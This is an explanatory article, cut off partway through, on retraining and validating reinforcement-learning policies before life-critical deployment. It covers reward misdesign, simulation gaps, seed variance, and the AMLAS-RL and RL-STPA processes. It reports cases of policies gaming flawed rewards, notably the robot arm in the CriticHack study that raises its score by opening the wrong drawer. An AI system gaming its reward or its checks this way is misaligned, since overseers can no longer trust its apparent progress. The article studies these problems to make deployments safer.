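# Retraining and validating reinforcement-learning policies before life-critical deployment

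## What is a reinforcement-learning policy, and what makes a deployment life-critical?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually in a simulated environment, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the system observes. Researchers have trained policies to play board games, control robots, steer cars, keep aircraft apart and choose drug doses.

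A reinforcement-learning policy that controls an aircraft or a ventilator can kill people if it fails, so its developers need much more evidence of safety before releasing it than they would for a policy that plays a board game. In practice, they train the policy, test it, find a problem, make a change and train again, often over many rounds. At the end, they need evidence about failures so rare that ordinary testing may never produce one.

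### A policy that keeps aircraft apart

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained a policy to keep small aircraft safely apart when their routes cross. Their simulation had up to twenty aircraft in a circle of airspace 30 nautical miles in radius. The aircraft can hover, and the policy may change only their speed.

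The state describes the situation at one moment. For each aircraft, it contains its airspeed, the difference between that and its intended cruising speed, and the distance, bearing and relative velocity of every neighbour. The actions are to speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or keep the same speed. Once a second, the policy takes the state as input and assigns a probability to each action.

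The reward function scores each second of flight. When no conflict is predicted, an aircraft receives a small positive reward for flying near its desired speed. If current courses would bring it within 5 nautical miles of another aircraft, it receives a penalty that grows as that moment approaches. Once the two are within 5 nautical miles, an additional penalty grows as they get closer. Two aircraft within 500 feet of each other count as a near mid-air collision, which carries a penalty of 100, and the simulator removes them.

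The designers score behaviour and use training to find a rule for resolving conflicts that scores well. They don't write the rule themselves, so the score has to include every safety requirement they have.

### What the training maximises

The quantity that the learning algorithm tries to raise is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\right]$$

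Here π is the policy, T is the number of steps in an episode, and r_0, r_1 and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Aziz and Wei set it to 0.99 with steps of one second, so a collision penalty of 100 counts as about 55 in the present decision if it is a minute ahead, and about 5 if it is five minutes ahead.

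The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that can differ between episodes. In this example, that includes the number of aircraft, the angle at which their routes cross, the times at which they appear, and the policy's own random choices (it outputs probabilities, so the same state can lead to different actions). The small π beside it means that the average runs over the episodes this particular policy produces; a different policy would produce different ones. Aziz and Wei also average the result across the aircraft.

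Average return is an awkward training target when the concern is rare disasters, because they barely change it. Returns in the experiment ended up between about 75 and 83 points. A near mid-air collision carries a 100-point penalty, but if it happens once in 100,000 episodes, it lowers the average by only about 0.001 points. That gives the learning algorithm almost no signal. Designers can raise the penalty, but this helps only if the event occurs often enough in training for the algorithm to learn from it.

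### One training run, a retraining cycle, and learning in service

People use the word "training" for several activities, and much confusion about safety evidence starts there.

A training run is one execution of the learning algorithm from start to finish. Aziz and Wei's algorithm worked through eight copies of the simulator side by side and updated the network 200 times, on about 75 days of simulated traffic, or some 6.5 million simulated seconds. The policy tries, fails and tries again throughout, and none of this is retraining. It is simply how the algorithm works. (They did train each network design three times from different random starting points, which makes three runs per design.)

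In a retraining cycle, developers examine the policy after a training run ends, change the training and run it again. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts an established hazard-analysis method to learned policies and applies it to a simulated delivery drone. One training run took 20 million time steps. Developers using the method then test the finished policy under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and sluggish actuators, and analyse how its actions could lead to harm. If landings are sensitive to wind, they might put stronger wind into the simulator, or penalise hard touchdowns, and train again. They repeat this until the remaining hazards are acceptable. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) includes the same loop in its procedure for assembling safety evidence. When a policy fails verification, the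 developers may have to go back as far as the training plan.

A policy that learns in service keeps changing after release, in response to real traffic or real patients. Reinforcement learning allows this mathematically, and Senczyszyn and colleagues list updating from new experience among its characteristics that bear on safety. For life-critical use, however, developers generally freeze the policy before release. The support for this in recent sources is mostly implicit. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covers methods that engineers apply after training and before deployment, and a certificate from such methods gives little assurance if the network then changes. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* explicitly describes a possible trial in British airspace in which the policy,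 trained in simulation, does not update while it handles live traffic.

Neither work includes a count of fielded systems, so "generally" is based on how engineers approach the problem and on the fact that test results apply to one particular network. Freezing keeps the version in use the same as the version that was tested, though a developer can still retrain elsewhere and release a new version later.

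### Life-critical deployment and failure probability

A deployment is life-critical when the policy could kill or gravely injure someone by acting wrongly or failing to act. Engineers more often use the wider term "safety-critical", which the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also applies to systems that can damage property or the environment. The report's examples include flight control, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, reactor shutdown systems and chemical plant control. Whether a policy is life-critical depends on where it runs. Aziz and Wei's network is harmless in a simulator but would be life-critical if it set the speed of an aircraft carrying passengers.

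No such system is free of risk. The National Academies committee treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. People accept more risk from a military aircraft, for example, than from the same aircraft in commercial service. The risk can be very low. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, and at that rate a person who flew every day would expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

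To compare a policy with a figure like that, developers need its failure probability, which is the chance of a defined dangerous outcome per episode, mile or hour under the operating conditions. The lecture slides for *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) define this more formally as the rate at which a system violates its specification under a disturbance model, which is a statistical description of whatever may disrupt the system.

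The outcome needs an exact definition because the definition affects how many failures are counted. Aziz and Wei count a near mid-air collision when aircraft come within 500 feet, or about 150 metres, of each other. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of small drones that also fly fixed routes and adjust only their speed, uses a threshold of 100 metres. A pass at 120 metres would therefore count as a failure in the first study but not in the second.

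The operating conditions, meaning the situations the deployed policy will meet and how often it will meet each, matter at least as much. In tests on a layout of merging and crossing routes, one of Aziz and Wei's networks had no near mid-air collisions when at most five aircraft were present, but averaged 0.177 per episode when there were eleven or more. The same network would therefore have a very different failure probability in airspace that is crowded one day in ten than in airspace that is crowded all week. Operating conditions also include faulty inputs. Aziz and Wei assume that every aircraft's reported position is accurate, whereas the small-drone study deals with degraded satellite navigation.

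### Accuracy is not reliability

A policy's accuracy is the share of situations in which it takes the right action. A policy is reliable if it has a low probability of failing over a whole episode. People easily confuse accuracy with reliability, but the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a policy makes one decision a second on flights of one hour. On one flight in 10,000, another aircraft approaches from an unusual angle, and for twenty seconds the policy speeds up when it should slow down. Every other decision it makes is correct. Over 10,000 flights it makes 36 million decisions and gets 20 of them wrong, for an accuracy of 99.99994 per cent. But those 20 errors cause a near-collision, so operators who together run 10,000 flights a day would average one near-collision a day.

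Conversely, a policy might often choose slightly poor actions, such as slowing when it could have held its speed, and never endanger anyone because it makes these mistakes in situations where it has minutes to correct them.

Something like this shows up in Aziz and Wei's results, although their average score was speed-keeping and not accuracy in the strict sense. They tested networks with one, two and three processing layers:

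| Network | Time within 10 knots of desired speed | Near mid-air collisions per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three layers | 72.0% | 0.037 |
| One layer | 69.8% | 0.002 |
| Two layers | 65.2% | 0.001 |

The network that kept best to its desired speed had by far the most near-collisions, so anyone who ranked these three networks by speed-keeping alone would have picked the most dangerous one. Aziz and Wei suggest that the deeper network may have over-optimised the speed reward, which arrives every second, at the expense of the penalties for conflict, or that it may just have needed more training. The difference between 0.001 and 0.002 is too small to support a conclusion. Speed and safety also don't trade off at a fixed rate, since an older network design that Aziz and Wei ran for comparison did badly on both (57.4 per cent and 0.027).

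### Why a policy is harder to test than an image classifier

An image classifier, a network that labels a photograph "pedestrian" or "bicycle", is fairly simple to test. The tester collects photographs with known labels, runs them through the network and counts the errors. A mistake on one photograph does not affect the result on the next.

A policy's actions determine which situations it meets next. Suppose the separation policy wrongly adds 5 knots and holds the new speed for one minute. The aircraft is then about 500 feet too far along its route, a distance equal to the radius of a near mid-air collision in Aziz and Wei's simulator. The next decision starts from this worse position. If it is also wrong, the aircraft may reach states that training hardly covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a robustness check at every time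 step and still violate safety over a long episode, because small errors compound.

Testers usually have no known correct action to compare with the policy's choice. A person can say what the right label for a photograph is, but in a state with nine aircraft, nobody may know which of the three speed commands is best. Reinforcement learning was used to find that out. Imrie and colleagues conclude that testers should judge sequences of steps rather than individual state-action pairs. In their worked example, one requirement is that a wheeled delivery vehicle spend no more than 20 time steps in a hazardous zone, which no single decision can satisfy or violate.

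So a tester has to run each new policy, in a simulator or in the world, and see which situations it leads to. Scoring the policy on a fixed set of situations is not enough.

### Where such policies stand in 2026

How much harm a policy can do also depends on who carries out its decisions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into three levels on this basis. At the first level, the system assists and a human takes every action. At the second, the system may act under full oversight by a human who can override it at any time. At the third, the system has full authority, and a human either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

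Marzari and colleagues judge that deployment in high-stakes settings remains limited across all fields because rigorous guarantees are lacking. They say interest has grown in driving and energy systems. A driving policy has to act on its own from second to second, even if a supervisor can take over. In industrial control, it is more natural for a policy to adjust the plant while operators supervise it. In medicine, treatment policies are mainly found in research, and they usually advise a clinician.

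Aviation has examples at every level of authority, nearly all experimental. The policy in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs Britain's en-route air traffic control. The policy is still in simulation. In the proposed trial, it would only recommend headings and altitudes to a human controller, who could reject them. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on a policy that would move an aircraft's control surfaces itself to avoid hitting terrain. Test programmes have let learned policies fly fighter aircraft with safety pilots aboard.

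European regulators are only now addressing reinforcement learning. EASA's earlier guidance deferred it to a later issue, and so do the rules EASA has since proposed, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

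## Why does a single training run rarely produce a deployable policy?

Practitioners seldom get the policy they want from their first training run. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92 per cent of them had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

Engineers may need to retrain a policy because the reward was faulty, the simulator was wrong, the run produced a poor policy by chance, or they discovered that they had specified the wrong goal. Running the same training for longer fixes few of these problems and makes some of them worse.

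### Rewards that misprice what matters

If the reward function leaves out something important or gives it the wrong weight, more training makes the policy better at the wrong task.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score, even though staying parked is clearly better.

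The other two ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues applied a harder test, which measures how much crash risk a reward function tolerates. They looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here G is the total reward for a drive. Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −900. Then p is 0.9, so a car that crashes on one trip in ten, or about once every 95 kilometres, scores the same on average as a car that never moves, and even a slightly safer car scores higher.

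None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, on the team's rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. The strictest of them would have accepted a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.)

These were research projects, not cars on sale. A designer also has a reason to keep crash penalties low, since an untrained policy crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The problem continued after the papers they checked, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found driving rewards that were poorly formulated and did not account for the driving context.

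Experts make such mistakes even on tiny problems. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train an agent in a small grid world, where it had to drink at one corner before it could eat at another. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the expert's final reward function did not do the task. Many experts had scored each situation by how good it looked, forgetting that rewards add up over an episode. One expert rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking.

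Of the final rewards, 83 per cent worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners. This fits the earlier argument in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that designers write a reward with particular scenarios in mind, and a new scenario exposes what they left out.

A policy can also exploit a flawed reward while appearing to improve. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that estimates from camera frames whether the robot has done what it was told. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer more often, up 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the team instead based the reward on the simulator's record of the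 task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

In most failures the arm achieved little, and Robometer gave these low scores. But it scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one. Luo and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this training, in which each outcome's frequency is multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score, and the frequencies are then rescaled to total 100 per cent. If the factor for opening either drawer were twice that for the other failures, successes would rise from 17 to about 26 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to about 21 per cent. After the actual training, the figures were 27 and 25 per cent.

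More training against the same reward would reinforce the same fault, but changing the reward fixed it. Luo and colleagues scored each attempt again on images in which every object except the requested one was back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer counted as progress. Successes then rose by 14.1 points, with no clear rise in wrong-drawer failures.

### Rare disasters barely move the average

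A reward function can rank every outcome in the right order and still produce a dangerous policy, because rare disasters barely change the average reward, as the aircraft example showed. Suppose the reward function deducts 1,000 points for a crash, and a habit such as cutting a corner causes one crash in 100,000 episodes. The crashes lower the average reward by 0.01 points per episode. If cutting the corner also saves time worth 0.02 points per episode, the risky policy scores 0.01 points higher on average, so training favours it. A fleet running 10,000 episodes a day would then crash about once every ten days.

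In general, the risky habit wins whenever

$$g > p\,C$$

where g is the extra reward it earns per episode, p is the probability that it causes a crash, and C is the penalty. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 before the careful policy won.

Longer training does not correct the habit. A run of 10,000 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such crash, so the algorithm will probably get no evidence against the habit. A run of many millions of episodes would contain enough crashes to show how much they reduce the average reward, but the habit would still earn more on average than avoiding it.

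Increasing the penalty for failure can produce a policy that never completes its task. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses a simple driving task in which a car on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The reward is 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash. With a much larger crash penalty, the car learned to drive in circles, avoiding the walls but never reaching the goal.

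Discounting also makes crashes seem less serious than they are. Suppose a slow route always reaches the goal, and a fast route gets there 20 steps sooner but crashes one time in ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay cuts the slow route's 100 points to about 82. The fast route averages 85 points, 90 from its successes minus 5 for its crashes, so training favours it.

The method in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* pauses training at regular intervals to test the current policy from each region of the map. The test can measure the chance of reaching the goal rather than inferring it from the reward. Training then concentrates on the weak regions, by starting more episodes there or reusing experience from them more often. On the two benchmarks, this made performance more even across the map and raised the chance of reaching the goal.

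So extra training can help with rare dangers if developers aim it at them, but that means changing the training, not just extending it. The method also needs starting situations that divide into a fairly small number of regions, and it tests one representative situation from each. Dividing them is easy on a grid, but it would be much harder when the danger is a child running into the road halfway through a journey, because that has little to do with where the car started.

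### The simulation gap

A policy trained in a simulator learns what works in that simulator, including anything that works only because the simulator is inaccurate. Developers try to prevent this by randomising the simulator. At the start of each episode, it draws settings such as mass, friction, wind or sensor delay from a range, and the policy has to do well across all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\, J(\pi, \xi) \,\right]$$

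Here ξ is the simulator's settings for one episode, P is the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and J is the expected return from the previous section. Developers hope that real-world conditions fall within the range P covers, so that the policy has already been trained on similar ones.

*A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in 8,192 simulated environments at once. The policy succeeded in nearly all of them within 100 rounds of training. The developers then replayed its movements on a real robot arm. This can show that the movements are physically sound, but it is a weaker test than letting the policy react to real sensor readings.

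Randomisation covers only what the engineers thought to vary. A flight simulator that doesn't model ice, for example, cannot randomise it. The engineers also choose P, and if severe gusts are rare under P, they barely affect the average, just as with rare crashes. Making every range very wide has a drawback too, because a policy that cannot identify the current conditions may have to be cautious in all of them.

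Developers can't treat randomised training as proof that a policy will cope. Senczyszyn and colleagues randomise the simulator during training, but they still test the policy afterwards under disturbances, including winds of up to 40 miles per hour and a sensor with up to half its field of view blocked.

Training can also differ from deployment in the information the policy receives. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) points out that the learned policies that flew a modified F-16 in mock combat received their opponent's state directly, possibly as fewer than 100 numbers. In real operations, an aircraft would have to estimate that state from radar and other sensors, which can lose their target or raise false alarms that a policy trained on direct state data would never have encountered.

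More training in the same simulator cannot prepare a policy for conditions the simulator leaves out, so developers have to improve the simulator or train on the real equipment. *RL-100* (2025) reports training on physical robots, with fewer than 100 hours of data collection across all tasks. People controlled the robots for 804 episodes, and the policies ran about 7,000 more on their own. In a bowling task, the robot succeeded consistently after about 190 practice episodes. Practice on real equipment includes failures, which are tolerable in bowling but unacceptable with passengers aboard.

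When a policy transfers well to hardware, its faults transfer too. Luo and colleagues ran their drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, and the policy trained with Robometer did so in 24.2 per cent.

### The same training, run twice

Training involves many random choices, from the network's initial weights to the actions it tries. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and changing it can greatly change the result even if the code, reward and simulator stay the same.

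In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, even though both groups came from the same distribution. Anyone who saw only the two averaged curves would have thought they showed different algorithms, one clearly better.

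Henderson and colleagues also got different average scores (1,939, 834 and 205) from three implementations of the same algorithm, using the same network size on the same task. At the time, researchers rarely ran enough repetitions to notice such problems. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and advises running several. Luo and colleagues trained five policies with each of their two main rewards, then repeated the comparison with three more policies per reward. All of the first five Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation.

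Variation between training runs still makes many comparisons uncertain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods in which a language model writes the reward function, trains policies with it and revises it. Of 30 design choices that researchers had thought might help, only four clearly did. In one round of one method, eight candidate rewards produced policies with success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Differences between the rewards no doubt explain much of that spread, but only one policy was trained on each, so the random seed may explain some of it.

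An operator installs one network, so a good average over seeds does not show that the installed network is sound. Picking the best of several runs can mislead too. Suppose ten policies each fail on average once in 1,000 episodes, and the developers test each for 1,000 episodes. Each policy has about a 37 per cent chance of a perfect record, so there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will have one. The developers could easily choose that policy and believe it was safer than the others, so they need to test it again on fresh episodes.

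Rerunning the same training with a new seed can fix a failure caused by an unlucky seed, but not one caused by a bad reward or simulator. Extending the unlucky run is less reliable, because the policy may have converged on poor behavior that more training won't change.

### Requirements that appear once the policy does

Engineers often discover a requirement by watching a policy break it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

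Before a training algorithm can use a requirement like "do not hurt the patient", someone has to turn it into a force limit and choose the number. Requirements about how the robot should behave can be hard to settle. When two members of the research team rated videos of trained policies, they mostly agreed on whether the policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but agreed less on whether it had done so in the way they would expect (0.54). The result is plausible, but it comes from only two raters.

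Longer training won't reveal a requirement that is missing from the specification. Designers have to revise the specification first, then the reward and the tests. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to revise a reward when designers have seen how a policy behaves and understand better what they want. They are more worried about designers who adjust the reward until one algorithm happens to perform well, because the reward may then suit only that algorithm.

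Booth and colleagues found that how well a reward function works can depend on the discount factor. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions in a grid world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a correlation of 0.07). So a developer who changes the discount factor or the algorithm late in a project may also have to revisit the reward, and any such change can introduce a regression.

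### How many cycles does it take?

Published counts of retraining cycles are scarce, especially for life-critical policies. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. This supports the claim that one run is seldom enough, but it doesn't show how many runs are needed.

Most of the available figures don't measure how many training runs it takes to produce a deployable policy. The experts in Booth and colleagues' grid world tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, but they had only an hour and a toy problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Those who received an alignment score after each change made an average of 44 adjustments, and the others made 50. Participants checked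 these edits against recorded flights, with no new training in between. When the researchers then trained policies with the resulting weights, the landers touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the group that received scores and 20 per cent for the other group.

Some projects train dozens or hundreds of policies. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports training more than 500, at 12 to 72 hours each, in a study of simulated arm movements, but the aim was to compare reward terms, not to prepare a policy for use. Senczyszyn and colleagues ran 50 trials just to choose the settings for their drone's main training run. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one search for a good reward typically took 24 to 40 policy trainings. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights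 of existing terms rather than changing the reward's structure.

More cycles don't guarantee success either. Search tried to train a policy to fly a simulated F-16 down a tunnel. He first penalised distance from the centre, then rewarded the aircraft for passing a series of targets, then made each target worth more than the last. He also changed what the policy could observe. Neither kind of network he tried got through reliably, but a very simple conventional controller did.

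Some policies have also gone to hardware with no retraining on real data. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes a robot that learned in simulation to get upright from any starting pose. The developers then ran the policy on the real robot without adjusting it. Luo and colleagues did the same with their drawer policies. These cases show that a policy does not always need another training run after it leaves the simulator, but the developers may still have needed more than one run in simulation to produce it.

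Running on hardware does not make a policy deployable either. Luo and colleagues' best policies on the real arm, which were trained on the simulator's own record of success, opened the correct drawer in 20 per cent of trials. Under the US Air Force test guidance that Search cites, a risk is negligible only if it is as rare as one in 10 million.

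## What happens in a retraining cycle, and what have flight programmes reported?

In a retraining cycle, developers find a failure in the policy, reproduce it, diagnose it, make a change, retrain and retest. They rarely know at first what kind of fault caused the failure.

### The steps of a cycle

Suppose a delivery drone hits a tree in gusty wind during a simulated test. The developers may have found the crash in routine testing or with a program that searches for failures.

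To reproduce the crash, they need the exact version of the network, the drone's starting position, the wind at every moment and the random seed. They then restart the drone a few seconds before impact and run it many times with small variations. If it hits the tree in 150 of 200 attempts, the fault is consistent and they have a failure rate to compare with the retrained network's. They will need far more attempts to tell whether a change has helped if the drone hits the tree only once.

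Real crashes are harder to reproduce because nobody records every gust. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety questions for developers to answer with evidence. One goal it sets is that the system keeps enough information to analyse the policy's behaviour after a failure.

To diagnose the fault, the developers compare the failed episode with other evidence:

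| What the developers find | Probable fault | What they change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risky behaviour earns more reward than the safe alternative | Reward function | Penalties or weights |
| The real drone crashes in conditions where the simulated one does not | Simulator | The model of the wind, motors or sensors |
| Training hardly ever included this situation | Training situations | How often episodes include it |
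| The policy's inputs don't reveal that the wind has changed | Network | Its inputs, or its memory of recent ones |
| Policies from other random seeds don't crash here | Unlucky run | The seed |

More than one fault may be present. Developers who change the reward and the simulator at the same time may stop the crashes without learning which change stopped them.

Developers then train again, either from scratch or from the existing network. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) describe starting from scratch as the usual practice and compare it to rewriting a whole program every time it fails a test. They also point out that published training figures usually cover only the final run. If each run took 20 million steps and the developers restarted nine times, developing the policy took 200 million steps.

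Finally, the developers retest. The new policy is a different network, so they have to repeat the tests the old one passed as well as the one it failed.

### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues, at the University of York, turned this loop into a documented process called AMLAS-RL. They adapted it from a method for networks that learn from labelled examples. It has six stages:

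1. **Safety scoping.** The developers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the policy must meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate those requirements into a form that engineers can train and test against.
3. **Data management.** There is no fixed dataset to check, so they write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers don't see.
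4. **Model learning.** The developers write the reward function, train one or more policies and choose the best by internal testing.
5. **Model verification.** The separate team tests that policy, concentrating on situations where it might be unsafe.
6. **Model deployment.** Engineers install the policy in the complete system, try it in realistic scenarios and log sequences of behaviour that lead to faults.

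Each stage also produces part of the argument for the safety case. If the policy fails to meet a requirement, the developers return to whichever earlier stage could have caused the problem. If no candidate passes the internal tests, for example, the process cannot continue, and they may have to rethink the training plan or the requirements. After a fault in the complete system, they might go back to model learning with the log, or add a rule that overrides the policy's action.

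Imrie and colleagues illustrate the process with a simulated delivery vehicle. Its policy takes 48 range-sensor readings and sets the speed of two wheels. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones.

The reward function pays the vehicle for getting closer to its destination, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in a hazardous zone and 10 for a collision. (The published formula subtracts a negative number for each penalty, which would actually reward crashing. The vehicle's behaviour suggests that this is a misprint, but the same slip in the code would have ruined the training run.)

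The training plan called for an initial 500 episodes. The developers and the verification team then tested the policy:

| | Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in hazardous zones | No more than 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
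| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The verification team also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, and used it to calculate a success rate of 60.4 per cent. The policy seemed acceptable at that rate, but it missed two of its three targets when the team started the vehicle 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the developers could not tell whether the true success rate was above 60 per cent. The 57.6 per cent from the harder test has a margin of about 6 points, so it doesn't clearly show a failure either. The hazardous-zone figures are averages, but the requirement sets a limit for each mission. Even with an average of 16 steps, many missions could last well over 20.

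Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. They don't report a second round of training, so we don't know whether it would have fixed the vehicle. If the developers added more training runs that start near the obstacle, the verification team would need new tests, because the developers would know about the old one.

The example's requirements are also much looser than a life-critical system would need. A fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day could hit obstacles 100 times a day and fail to arrive 400 times without breaching either probability limit. The collision limit is about 900,000 times the fatality risk of a commercial jet flight, though a collision need not kill anyone. Imrie and colleagues were concerned about the danger to workers sent to recover a damaged vehicle. The same six stages could be used with much stricter limits, but 1,000 trials would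 be far too few to check them.

### Hazard analysis that feeds back into training

A verification team can only test for dangers it has thought of, so Senczyszyn and colleagues designed RL-STPA to find more dangers. It builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures to control a system. These failures can occur even when every component works as intended.

Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a damaged drone. They then consider how each control action could cause one. The system might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or too late.

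In a conventional drone, analysts can trace a late turn to the part of the software that avoids obstacles, but a neural network has no separate part for that task. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into three phases (take-off and cruise, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and test the whole policy in each.

They ran 20 episodes of obstacle avoidance at each wind speed. The drone succeeded every time in calm air, in 95 per cent of episodes at 4.5 metres per second, in 55 per cent at 9 and in 40 per cent at 18. With three trees instead of one, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time in calm air. The flight paths showed that it didn't steer hard enough among the three trees, and that in wind it sometimes steered too little and sometimes too much. Even in calm air with a single tree, it passed closer to the tree than the permitted 25 centimetres, although every episode was counted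 as a success.

The developers could restrict the drone or retrain it. Senczyszyn and colleagues call the existing policy safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resemble those in training. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes (95 per cent), and a true failure rate as high as one in four could produce that result.

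To prepare the drone for stronger winds, the team extended training by 3 million steps at each wind level and penalised the drone for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper does not include the results, but the slides for an earlier talk, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), show that the success rate rose from 55 to 95 per cent after the team added wind to the training.

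If each figure again came from 20 episodes, chance alone would be unlikely to explain such a large rise. However, the team did not give the number of episodes in the slides, or report whether the new policy still did well in calm air or among three trees. The drone also practised at the wind levels used in the original tests, so the result may not carry over to gusts that change speed or direction. (The slides and the paper disagree on a detail as well. In the slides, the original policy kept its minimum distance from a single tree in calm air.)

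### Repair from examples of safe behaviour

More practice in a dangerous situation helps only if the policy eventually discovers what to do there. Tappler and colleagues instead give the policy examples of safe behaviour near the point of failure. They tested this on levels of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where failure means losing a life.

Their program first searches for a route through a level. Whenever the character dies, the program backs up to an earlier point and tries something else. The points it backs up to are dangerous but survivable, which makes them good places to test a policy. The program found 31 such points in the third level and 16 in the fourth. The testers start the policy at each point and let it play on, replacing one action in a hundred with a random one.

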